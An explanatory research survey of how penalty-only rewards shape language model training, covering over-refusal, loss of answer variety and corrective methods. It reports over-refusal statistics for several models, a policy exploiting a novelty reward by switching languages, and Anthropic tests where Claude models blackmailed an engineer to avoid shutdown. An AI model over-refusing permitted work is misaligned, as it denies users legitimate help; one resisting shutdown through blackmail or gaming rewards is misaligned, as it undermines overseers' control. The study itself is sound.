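Mostly negative rewards have the opposite effect. With a third common formula, rewards tend to be negative early in training because the discriminator easily recognises an untrained agent. Agents then often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues corrected both biases by learning a reward for the state after the end instead of fixing it at zero. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a similar result for an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly. Since death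 implicitly earns 0, the agent seeks it if all other rewards are negative and avoids it if no rewards are negative.

Under a penalty-only reward, permitted steps earn 0, so finishing without a violation earns the same as stopping at once. Any risk of a violation therefore makes stopping the better choice. If an agent has a 2% chance of breaking a rule at each of 20 steps, carrying on incurs an average of 0.4 penalties, while stopping incurs none. Completing the task would have to earn more than 0.4 penalties' worth of reward to make carrying on worthwhile. A chatbot faces a milder version of the same choice, since each additional sentence is another chance to write something the rule penalises.

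### Doing nothing as the safe default

Some methods for preventing side effects are designed never to penalise inaction. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. The method measures this change by comparing each action with doing nothing, so doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. Only the task reward gives the agent a reason to act, and if the penalty is too heavy, the agent will do nothing.

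If the penalty compares the world with one in which the agent had never acted, the agent might rescue a vase, collect the reward and then throw the vase away, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids this, but doing nothing can also cause harm. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that an agent then incurs no penalty for damage that would also follow from doing nothing. A driverless car that stops steering may crash, so continuing along the road would be a better default.

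### From evasive assistants to over-refusal

For chatbots, the usual null response is a refusal or an evasive answer. *Constitutional AI* (2022) notes that an assistant that answers "I don't know" to everything would be harmless but useless. It describes an earlier Anthropic assistant, trained on human feedback, that often refused to answer controversial questions and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. Anthropic traced this to the crowdworkers who compared the assistant's answers and rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

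Constitutional AI kept the rule against helping with unethical requests but required the assistant to always engage with the request and explain any refusal. Output-centred safety training, a later approach, judges the content of the answer instead of the request alone.

Refusing harmless requests, or *over-refusal*, remained common for some time. Lambert recalls early chatbots that wouldn't explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process, but says such refusals have since become less prominent. The decline was uneven. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested models judging texts while playing people from different social groups. False refusals fell in newer Llama and Qwen models but rose in Gemma 2, whose 9-billion-parameter version refused 13% of requests to judge whether a text was offensive.

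*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026 with 5,914 harmless prompts, mostly from over-refusal benchmarks. Jordan counted a response as a refusal only if two judge models from other developers agreed, and counted blocks by the providers' separate safety classifiers on their own. The older benchmarks now produce few refusals. Jordan also selected 60 questions about which institution of some type deserves a particular criticism, all of which Claude Opus 5 had refused at least once in four attempts. When asked these questions in new conversations, Opus 5 answered 29% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25% and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. Because Jordan chose questions that Opus 5 had already refused, these figures show that such refusals persist but not how common they are.

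Refusals also differ by topic. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The article links these refusals to Anthropic's protective policies. In its cybersecurity coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

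### Refusals that the model learned from examples

Penalties don't explain every refusal. A classifier can block a prompt regardless of how the model was rewarded, and developers also teach refusals directly, by rewarding them, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, or by training models on example refusals. Penalties can even make refusals rarer, as in the experiment by Razin and colleagues where both responses in most pairs were refusals.

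Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, show that training a model on example refusals, without any penalty, can make it refuse harmless requests too. They took a version of Llama 3 whose refusal behaviour another developer had removed, and trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals. They then tested it on harmless rewrites of those requests, such as a question about stealing documents from a filing cabinet that became one about retrieving them "legally and securely". The model refused 3.6% of the rewrites before training and all of them afterwards.

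They also trained the same model with reinforcement learning, using a rule that checked whether its responses were harmful. Both kinds of training in the table included harmless requests from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The figures show how often the model refused harmless prompts.

| Harmless prompts | Before training | After example refusals | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
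| Everyday requests (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Database queries (SQL-1K) | 1% | 99% | 2% |
| Sensitive-sounding requests (JailbreakBench) | 10% | 96% | 67% |
| Difficult cases (OR-Bench-Hard) | 17% | 99.9% | 98% |

Training on examples made the model refuse even mathematics problems, whereas reinforcement learning mainly affected prompts that resembled harmful ones. Xue and colleagues don't report how their rule scored refusals, so the results in the last column may reflect a reward for refusing as well as a penalty for harm.

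Gao and colleagues found a similar difference for "I don't know". Their Llama model originally got 81.7% of a set of multiple-choice science questions right. After training on examples of "I don't know" for factual questions it was unsure about, it abstained on 87.8% of the science questions. After reinforcement learning with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, it abstained on 18.1%. So when a model refuses too widely, penalties may not be the cause.

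To separate the two causes, a researcher could train copies of one model on the same prompts, one with example refusals but no penalties and another with penalties but no examples. The second copy's refusals would earn 0, like any other permitted response. If penalties cause over-refusal, this copy should refuse more when a larger share of its training prompts lead to violations, and less once good answers earn a positive reward. It should also use whatever null responses the original model already gave, perhaps vague replies or questions to the user.

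Refusals learned from examples should instead keep the examples' wording and be most common on prompts similar to those in the examples. Xue and colleagues found this effect of similarity: when training also included harmless requests, the model refused 71% of the harmless rewrites closest to the training prompts and 45% of the least similar ones.

Checkpoints saved between training stages could help show whether an existing model's tendency to refuse came from penalties in reinforcement learning. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measures this tendency by adding up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal phrases. A researcher could calculate this total at each checkpoint. Any rise before reinforcement learning began could not have come from its penalties.

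The two causes can also work together. Granite 2B originally abstained on only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems. Jha and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone didn't raise this rate, because the model almost never sampled "I don't know". When they first trained it on examples that paired "I don't know" with questions it had got wrong, reinforcement learning produced abstention rates from 5%, when the reward for "I don't know" was −0.95, to 96%, when the reward was 0. So even if a developer finds refusals among the training examples, penalties may still have made the model's refusals much more common.

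## Training methods that keep permitted answers varied

Rejection sampling gives a developer the filtered model without any training. It draws answers from the reference model and discards those that break the rule. If the reference model follows the rule with probability P, getting one permitted answer takes 1/P samples on average. That is about 1.05 samples for a rule the model follows 95% of the time, but 1,000 for a rule it follows 0.1% of the time.

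Discarding violations doesn't favour refusals either. In the earlier example with 100 prompts, a shared refusal logit raised refusals from 1% to 87% in four gradient steps. Discarding the faulty 60% of answers raises refusals only to 2.5%, because refusals and good answers grow by the same factor.

The drawback is that the developer pays for the extra samples every time a user asks something, and can't show an answer until a checker has passed it.

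### Fine-tuning on the survivors

To avoid that recurring cost, the developer can collect surviving answers once and fine-tune the model to imitate them. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this minimises the *forward KL* divergence from the filtered model f to the policy π:

KL(f ‖ π) = Σ f(y) · log( f(y) / π(y) )

The survivors are samples from f, so raising their average log-probability lowers this divergence by the same amount. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret STaR and RAFT, which fine-tune a model on its own high-scoring answers, in a similar way.

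In a softmax with one logit per answer, the average step moves each logit by f(y) − π(y). In the usual 60/30/6/4 example, the first step is −0.60 for the forbidden answer, +0.45 for A, +0.09 for B and +0.06 for C. A again gains most at first, but the steps stop only when the policy matches the filtered model. If A were at 96%, as it was after training on penalties, the next step would lower its logit by 0.21. The KL penalty with β = 0.001 lowered it by only 0.00012 in the same position.

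Fine-tuning on survivors corrects the early lead that misdirects penalty training. It still needs 1/P samples to get each training example, and Kruszewski and colleagues warn that a model can overfit to a finite pool. C makes up 10% of the filtered model's outputs, but a pool of 20 survivors has a 12% chance of containing no C, and a model trained repeatedly on such a pool will learn not to produce C.

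### Why banning tokens gives a different result

Enforcing the rule while the model writes takes less compute. At each step, this method sets the probability of any forbidden token to zero and rescales the others. No answer can then break the rule, and the developer discards nothing, but the answers' probabilities differ from those under the filtered model.

Suppose a chatbot opens with "Great" 80% of the time and "Good" 20%. After "Great", it writes "question" 90% of the time and "point" otherwise. After "Good", it writes "question" 20% of the time and "idea" otherwise. The developer bans the word "question".

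| Opening | Reference model | With the token ban | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great question" | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| "Great point" | 8% | 80% | 33% |
| "Good question" | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| "Good idea" | 16% | 20% | 67% |

The ban doesn't affect the first word, since "Great" and "Good" are both allowed. The chatbot still starts with "Great" 80% of the time, and because the ban then removes "question", it can only continue with "point". The filtered model starts with "Great" less often because 90% of the openings that start with it are forbidden. Token bans therefore favour answers that start like the banned one, which are often its closest substitutes.

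The developer could correct this by keeping each answer with a probability equal to the share of continuations that the ban allowed, 10% for "Great point" and 80% for "Good idea". In longer texts, this probability is the product of the shares at every step. In this example, the correction keeps 24% of the answers, the same share as rejection sampling, so the ban saves compute only by skipping it.

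### Two ways to miss the target

A trained model rarely matches the filtered model exactly, so the result depends on which errors training penalises most. Forward KL is infinite if the policy never gives some permitted answer, but it is only 0.05 for a policy with 5% violations and otherwise perfect proportions. *Reverse KL*, KL(π ‖ f), swaps the two distributions. It is infinite if the policy ever breaks the rule, but only 0.29 for a policy that always answers A. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL to a softened version of the filtered model, which approaches KL(π ‖ f) as β shrinks.

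(The forward KL *penalty* in an earlier section is something else. It ties the policy to the reference model, and GX-Chen and colleagues prove that it doesn't in general amount to forward KL training towards any fixed target.)

The α-divergences lie between the two:

D_α(π, f) = [ 1 − Σ π(y)^α · f(y)^(1−α) ] / ( α(1 − α) )

α-divergences approach forward KL as α goes to 0 and reverse KL as α goes to 1. Kruszewski and colleagues illustrate the difference with three answers, the middle of which is forbidden. The filtered model gives each of the other two a probability of 50%. The table shows how far three policies are from the filtered model.

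| Policy (permitted / forbidden / permitted) | α near 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% / 34% / 33% | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.47 |
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.33 |
| 1% / 10% / 89% | 1.67 | 1.05 | 1.78 |

With α near 0, the reference model is the best of the three, although it breaks the rule a third of the time. At α = 0.9 it is the worst, behind even the policy that almost never gives one of the permitted answers.

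Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the divergence splits into one term for violations and another for wrong proportions among permitted answers. At α = 0.5, the reference model's entire divergence of 0.75 comes from violations. For the 80/10/10 policy, 0.21 comes from violations and 0.37 from the uneven proportions of its permitted answers. As α approaches 1, the violation term grows without limit and the other doesn't, so the ranking of the policies depends only on compliance.

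All these divergences are zero at the filtered model, so a flexible enough model trained to convergence would end up there whichever one was used. GX-Chen and colleagues think language models are flexible enough for this argument to apply. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the choice of divergence, but they leave open whether that choice matters because the model is not flexible enough or because it changes the path of training. They suggest testing this by raising α gradually during a run. In the later three-token experiment, Dymetman, one of the paper's co-authors, found that starting from a policy trained at a moderate β greatly reduced collapse, which suggests that the path matters at least in small models.

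### α-DPG, step by step

Kruszewski and colleagues' algorithm, α-DPG, trains towards the filtered model with whichever α the developer chooses. (DPG stands for distributional policy gradient.) The current policy writes a few answers to each problem, four in their experiments, and a checker marks them. For every permitted answer, the algorithm calculates the probability that the filtered model would give it, π_ref(y)/P. Nobody knows P in advance, so the algorithm estimates it from the same four answers by averaging π_ref(y)/π(y) and counting rejected answers as zero. Each answer then gets the score

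min( ( f(y) / π(y) )^(1−α) − 1, 10 )

Finally, the algorithm subtracts the average score of the other answers to the same problem and makes an ordinary policy-gradient update.

The score is high for permitted answers that the policy now gives too rarely. The next table applies the formula to the collapsed policy from the earlier example, in which A had a probability of 95.8%.

| Answer | Policy | Filtered model | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.25 | Score at α = 0.999 |
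|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 1% | 0% | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A | 95.8% | 75% | −0.22 | −0.17 | −0.0002 |
| B | 2.0% | 15% | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.002 |
| C | 1.2% | 10% | 7.3 | 3.9 | 0.002 |

At α = 0.999, the scores almost exactly match those of a penalty-only reward, with −1 for the forbidden answer and about 0 for everything else. At lower values of α, each appearance of B or C pushes it strongly back towards its old share. This works against the winner-takes-all effect of ordinary gradient steps, but only while B and C still appear in the samples.

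The test used Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs. Kruszewski and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 theorems and tested it on 200 others. Their version of GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation and uses the KL penalty only where the table gives a β.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 86.5 |
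| GRPO | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

GRPO made single attempts much more reliable, but the model could prove 11 fewer theorems in 256 attempts than before training. With α = 0.25, it could prove four more than before training. A strong KL penalty did nearly as well, with three fewer theorems. α = 0.96 looks like the best compromise, with almost the same pass@1 as GRPO and ten more theorems at pass@256. But the neighbouring settings of 0.95 and 0.97 scored 84.5 and 81.5 at pass@256, so some of that gain is probably luck.

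The proofs themselves give more direct evidence of variety. Kruszewski and colleagues measured the chance that two proof steps drawn at random use different *tactics*, the commands that break a goal into simpler ones. The chance was 0.79 before training, 0.56 after GRPO and 0.78 with α = 0.25. On one theorem, the GRPO-trained model produced the same proof in all 16 attempts.

α-DPG needs the reference model's probability for every sampled answer, and without the cap of 10 on the scores it becomes unstable when α is about 0.5 or lower. The greater cost for a prohibition is weaker compliance. A failed proof does little harm, but Kruszewski and colleagues note that looser adherence could be more worrying when developers train a model to follow a policy. A developer could train at a low α and then discard the remaining violations as the chatbot answers. If 5% are left, that takes only 1.05 samples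 per answer, though the checker has to stay in place.

### Making every good answer equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues don't want to preserve the reference model's proportions. Their method, MARA (Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation), changes the reward so that the best policy gives every good answer the same probability. It picks an anchor z, the good answer that the reference model finds most likely, and gives each good answer y the reward

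r(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

"Good" means that the original reward is at or above some threshold. Other answers keep their original rewards.

The correction works because the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β). For a good answer y, that multiplier now contains π_ref(z)/π_ref(y), which cancels the answer's own reference probability. In the 60/30/6/4 example with β = 0.1, the anchor, A, still gets a reward of 0, while B gets 0.16 and C gets 0.20. These rewards give each of the three answers a third of the probability.

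The algorithm picks the anchor from the current training batch, so the change takes two lines of pseudocode and adds almost no overhead when training already uses a KL penalty. In the earlier experiment, this correction kept many runs of Qwen2.5-3B writing 1s and 2s in nearly equal numbers.

The results on harder tasks are less striking. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a reward model, treating the top-scoring part of each batch as good. On a set of creative questions, a different reward model scored GRPO's answers at 1.32 and MARA's at 1.45, or 1.60 when MARA used a forward KL penalty. The number of answers that differed in substance was 3.96 for GRPO, 4.14 for MARA and 4.62 for MARA with forward KL, with standard errors of about 0.25. But MARA did no better than GRPO on an embedding-based measure of variety, which fell from 0.220 before training to 0.193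 with GRPO and to 0.186 and 0.193 with the two versions of MARA.

They also added MARA to REINVENT, an algorithm for designing drug molecules. On one task, at the stricter of two quality thresholds, REINVENT found an average of 1,796 distinct good molecules with MARA and 1,614 without it, although its results without MARA varied by about 400 between runs. At the looser threshold, it found 6,834 with MARA and 6,569 without it, but the molecules found with MARA covered slightly fewer structurally different groups.

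MARA addresses the loss of variety that the filtered model inherits from a lopsided reference model. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, propose a similar method with an adjustable correction. They subtract γ · log π_ref(y) from the reward of each correct answer. The best policy then weights correct answers by π_ref(y) raised to the power 1 − γ/β, so γ sets where the policy falls between the filtered model and MARA's target.

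| Target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model (γ = 0) | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Halfway (γ = β/2) | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Equal probabilities (γ = β, as in MARA) | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Gai and colleagues also explain why the correction should apply only to correct answers. When they gave the bonus for unlikely answers to all answers, accuracy improved on Countdown, a number puzzle with many solutions, but fell on a set of mathematics problems with few solutions.

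Either correction is dangerous when the reward only penalises a forbidden phrase, because nonsense then counts as a good answer. Suppose a sensible answer has a log-probability of −30 and a string of random characters has −200. With β = 0.01, the random string's bonus is 1.7 larger than the sensible answer's, and this difference is more than the penalty for the forbidden phrase.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DMPO, which also moves towards equal probabilities, but only among the answers in a sampled group. It adds a term to GRPO that compares the policy's ranking of the sampled answers with their ranking by reward. If all the answers earn the same reward, the term pushes the policy to make them equally likely per token. On a benchmark of hard optimisation puzzles, the quality of DMPO's solutions averaged 43.9% of a near-optimal standard, compared with 40.1%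 for GRPO. These scores are indirect evidence of wider search, because they measure how good the solutions were, not how much they differed.

### Paying for variety directly

DARLING, a method from Meta, includes variety in the reward. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. They multiply each sampled answer's quality reward by the share of other answers in its group that differ from it in meaning.

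In a group of eight permitted answers, each with a quality of 1, six might open with the same compliment while the other two resemble nothing else in the group. Each of the six differs from two of the other seven answers and earns 0.29, while the remaining two differ from all seven and earn 1. After subtracting the group's average reward, the answers with the compliment have an advantage of −0.18 and the other two have +0.54. A penalty-only reward would have produced no update from this group. The average reward over many such groups equals d'Aliberti and colleagues' measure of variety, which is the chance that two correct answers use different solutions.

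Because the method multiplies an answer's reward by how unusual the answer is, its effect depends on the reward scale. If permitted answers earn 0 and violations earn −1, a permitted answer still earns 0 however unusual it is, and the method only penalises unusual violations more than common ones. To favour unusual permitted answers, the developer has to add 1 to every reward before multiplying.

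On NoveltyBench, which counts how many of a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 5.28 distinct answers before training, 2.08 after GRPO and 5.49 after DARLING. DARLING also had a higher judged win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, at 55.2% compared with 48.7% for GRPO. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 26.9 on pass@1 and 61.0 on pass@128 after DARLING, compared with 23.4 and 53.4 after GRPO.

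The NoveltyBench result also depends on leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step that magnifies small differences in a reward model's scores. With the division, DARLING averaged only 3.35 distinct answers. In mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that the division made little difference.

DARLING's main drawback is that it needs a trained classifier. For mathematics, the team collected solutions from eight models, had a 70-billion-parameter model label pairs of them as equivalent or not, and trained another model on the labels. A simpler version counted four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer, but the policy learned to exploit this by switching languages or commenting on the problem's difficulty. That version's pass@1 was 22.5, lower than GRPO's. DARLING also shares MARA's weakness when the reward only penalises,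 because nonsense usually differs from the other answers in the group.

### Weakening the push towards right answers

Zhu and colleagues make a much smaller change with W-REINFORCE, which penalises wrong answers at full strength but multiplies the reward for right answers by 0.1. The smaller reward weakens the feedback loop that reinforces whichever right answers the model happens to sample. The table compares W-REINFORCE with GRPO and with training on wrong answers only, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. AMC23 is another mathematics competition.

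| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@256 | AMC23 pass@1 | AMC23 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| W-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

W-REINFORCE had the best pass@1 of the three on every test and kept most of the advantage that penalties give at 256 attempts. The differences at 256 attempts on AIME and AMC23 are tiny, since one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. The stronger argument for the method is its stability in long runs, which training on wrong answers alone lacked.

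W-REINFORCE needs no extra model or reference probabilities, just a choice of weight. Zhu and colleagues tested only a weight of 0.1, and they recommend the method for models that are already strong. Because the method has no target distribution, it slows the loss of variety but doesn't set a point where the loss should stop.

### Drift without any difference in reward

Once a model trained this way complies perfectly, every answer it samples earns +0.1. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* proves that the model can still narrow further. When every answer earns the same positive reward and the algorithm subtracts no baseline, each batch raises the probability of the answers it happened to contain. These random updates cancel out on average, but they still lower entropy on average, under a condition on how entropy curves around the current policy.

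The same holds if every answer earns −1, which is more surprising because penalising common answers usually raises entropy. In the paper's experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most steps did raise entropy, but occasional large drops outweighed the increases. A penalty without a baseline gives every answer the same negative reward on any prompt where the model always breaks the rule.

The average loss per step grows with the square of the step size. With plain gradient steps, W-REINFORCE's weight of 0.1 would therefore slow this drift by a factor of 100. Subtracting the group average stops the drift in groups where all answers receive the same reward.

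For training in which some drift remains, the paper proposes a *conditional KL* penalty. An ordinary KL penalty increases both when the policy complies more often than the reference model and when it changes the proportions among permitted answers. Only the second change is unwanted, so the conditional penalty compares the two models' distributions over permitted answers, regardless of how often each complies.

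In the 60/30/6/4 example, the filtered model has an ordinary KL divergence of 0.92 from the reference model and a conditional divergence of zero. A model that always answers A has a conditional divergence of 0.29. The developer can therefore use a large β with the conditional penalty without preserving the reference model's violations. With a penalty of 1 for violations and β = 1, the best policy under the ordinary KL penalty still breaks the rule 35.6% of the time. Under the conditional penalty, the best policy is the filtered model for any β.

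To estimate the penalty, the algorithm calculates log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for each permitted answer in a group, which measures how much more likely the answer has become. It subtracts the average of these values from each one, multiplies the result by β and deducts that from the answer's reward, leaving the rewards for violations unchanged. If the collapsed policy, which gives A a 95.8% probability, produces seven A's and one B, then with β = 0.1 each A loses 0.03 and B gains 0.20.

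The algorithm needs at least two different permitted answers in a group. The collapsed policy produces neither B nor C in 77% of its groups of eight, so recovery from collapse would be slow. The method is better suited to preventing collapse, and it does not help on prompts where the model hardly ever complies.

In the paper's experiments, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on MATH with GRPO. A conditional penalty with β = 1 preserved the entropy of correct answers about as well as an ordinary KL penalty with β = 0.3, and gave consistently higher accuracy over 20 passes through the data. Training without either penalty gave higher accuracy on problems similar to the training set but did very badly on much harder ones. Some variety was still lost, which the paper attributes to different answers sharing parameters. The evidence comes from one small model.

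## How to write a prohibition

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to stop flattering its users. "Do not flatter the user" is broader than a ban on "Great question!" because it also covers praise for weak essays and bad business plans. No scoring rule will detect all flattery, but the developer can still influence what the chatbot does instead, and much of that work comes before training.

### Read what remains

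The easiest step is to sample answers from the reference model, discard those that the scoring rule flags, and read the rest. The remaining answers come from the filtered model, so they show where the probability would go if training worked perfectly.

Imagine doing this with prompts in which users share work that contains a mistake.

| Response | Reference model | After discarding flagged answers |
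|---|---|---|
| Praises the work | 60% | 0% |
| Doesn't praise the work but ignores the mistake | 10% | 25% |
| Points out the mistake | 26% | 65% |
| Declines to judge | 4% | 10% |

The rule detects only praise, so a quarter of the permitted answers still spare the user's feelings by leaving out the mistake. A larger penalty wouldn't change that. If the rule also flagged answers that leave out the mistake, 87% of the remaining answers would point it out and 13% would decline to judge. The wider rule requires a bigger change to the model, with a minimum KL divergence of 1.20 nats instead of 0.92.

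Answers in the same broad category can repeat the same wording, so the developer should also check the wording within each category. If most of the critical answers begin with "One small thing to consider", the penalty will probably make that the new stock phrase. Ordinary gradient steps can make it more common than its share of the surviving answers, as when A reached 96% instead of 75% in the four-response model.

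A response that makes up 1% of the survivors has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100 survivors and a 5% chance of not appearing in a sample of 300. Collecting 300 survivors takes about 750 samples in this example. Rare responses matter most when training includes a second reward that favours them, so the developer should also score the survivors with that reward and read the highest-scoring ones. The developer should also look for responses that recur across unrelated prompts, because shared parameters help them spread. Even a careful reading can miss the nearest unblocked strategy if the reference model almost never uses it.

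### Reward good answers as well as permitted ones

Widening the rule removes bad substitutes one at a time. The developer can instead score how good each permitted answer is, as OpenAI did when it changed its models' safety training in 2025.

Earlier models such as o3 learned to judge from the request whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of two requests for the same details of a circuit for igniting pyrotechnics. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one. The paper's alternative, *safe-completion* training, scores the answer itself. One reward model rates the answer's safety and another rates its helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two. An answer can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a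 refusal and suggesting safer alternatives.

The scores below are invented, but they show how this differs from a penalty-only reward.

| Answer to a risky request | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Penalty-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| General explanation without the dangerous details | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Refusal with a reason and a safer alternative | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
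| "I can't help with that" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty-only reward is the same for all three safe answers, whereas the product is highest for the general explanation. Under the product, a useless refusal scores no higher than dangerous instructions, so the instructions are discouraged only if some safe answer scores above zero. This makes the credit for indirect help essential. OpenAI also trained the model on examples of full answers, partial answers and explained refusals before reinforcement learning, so the model already had alternatives to sample.

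Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They sampled four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe on harmless and malicious requests. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of that gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and safety advice scores 2.

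A better test comes from human reviewers who judged answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%.

The released models showed a larger difference. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and by 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers to questions related to biological risks were moderately or highly harmful 14.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for o3. But the two models also differ in architecture, data and general ability. Even the controlled comparison changed both the example answers and the reward, so we can't tell from it how much the reward contributed. Yuan and colleagues also didn't measure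 whether the safe answers were varied.

Other researchers have tried to improve refusals without changing which requests the model refuses. The method in *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, aims to do this by adding explanations and constructive alternatives.

To discourage flattery, the developer could multiply a score for useful feedback by a score for honesty. Pointing out the mistake would then earn more than ignoring it or declining to judge. But the reward is now graded, so training at a small β may settle on whichever style of feedback the judge likes best. If the judge likes praise, some flattery will return. A graded reward does, however, make methods such as MARA safer to use.

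### Set a rate instead of a weight

A developer can usually say how often flattery would be tolerable, but not which penalty weight or value of β would achieve that. Dymetman gives a formula for converting one into the other when the penalty is 1:

β = 1 / [ log( μ / (1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − P) / P ) ]

Here μ is the target rate of compliance and P is the reference model's rate. In the flattery example, P is 40%, so a target of 98% requires a β of about 0.23.

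The developer can estimate P by running the scoring rule on a batch of reference samples. A rough estimate is enough, because if the true rate were 36% or 44%, the right β would be 0.22 or 0.24 instead of 0.23. Variation in P between prompts matters more. Suppose the model avoids flattery 5% of the time on half the prompts and 75% of the time on the rest. The average is still 40%, but with β = 0.23 the best policy complies about 80% of the time on the first half and over 99% on the second. Overall compliance is then about 90%, below the 98% target.

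Training may also stop before it reaches the best policy, so it makes sense to measure the rate as training proceeds and adjust the penalty. *Constrained reinforcement learning* does this automatically. The developer sets a limit d on how often a behaviour may occur, and the algorithm looks for a solution to

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ · ( C(π) − d )

J(π) is the expected reward for the main task, and C(π) is how often the policy shows the behaviour. The penalty weight λ rises while C(π) exceeds its limit and falls once C(π) is within it, so the penalty grows only as large as needed to enforce the limit.

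Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) tested this on video game agents in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They first tried fixed penalties, with seven weights for each rule. With only the marker rule, every weight produced compliance and many also led to good performance. With two rules, only 2 of the 49 combinations of weights produced an agent that complied and did the task well. With three rules, none of the 343 combinations did.

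Setting limits directly worked when Roy and colleagues imposed each rule on its own. When they imposed five rules at once, the agent obeyed them all but stopped making progress towards the goal. This null response appeared even though the agent also earned a reward for the task. The researchers solved the problem by adding a requirement that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes. Learning was fastest when the weight on that requirement could also strengthen the ordinary task reward.

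A chatbot's developer could follow the same pattern by allowing flattery in at most 2% of answers and refusals to judge in at most 5%, while requiring useful feedback in at least 90%. Yuan and colleagues cite Safe-RLHF as an earlier method that applies such a constraint to language model safety. The approach can fail under GRPO, however. If the penalty is the only reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels λ, so adjusting λ has no effect.

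Like a penalty, a limit on violations doesn't specify which of the permitted answers the model should give. The second and third requirements specify more of what the chatbot should do, but not how varied its feedback should be.

### Give reasons and examples

A model can satisfy a limit on the training prompts without learning the rule its developer intended. Anthropic ran into this when it tried to stop its Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes what worked.

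They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of scenarios much like the tests, in which the assistant had an opportunity to do something unethical and didn't take it. This reduced the rate of harmful actions in the tests only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in every example, but it also explained why. The best version of this data reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger dataset of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

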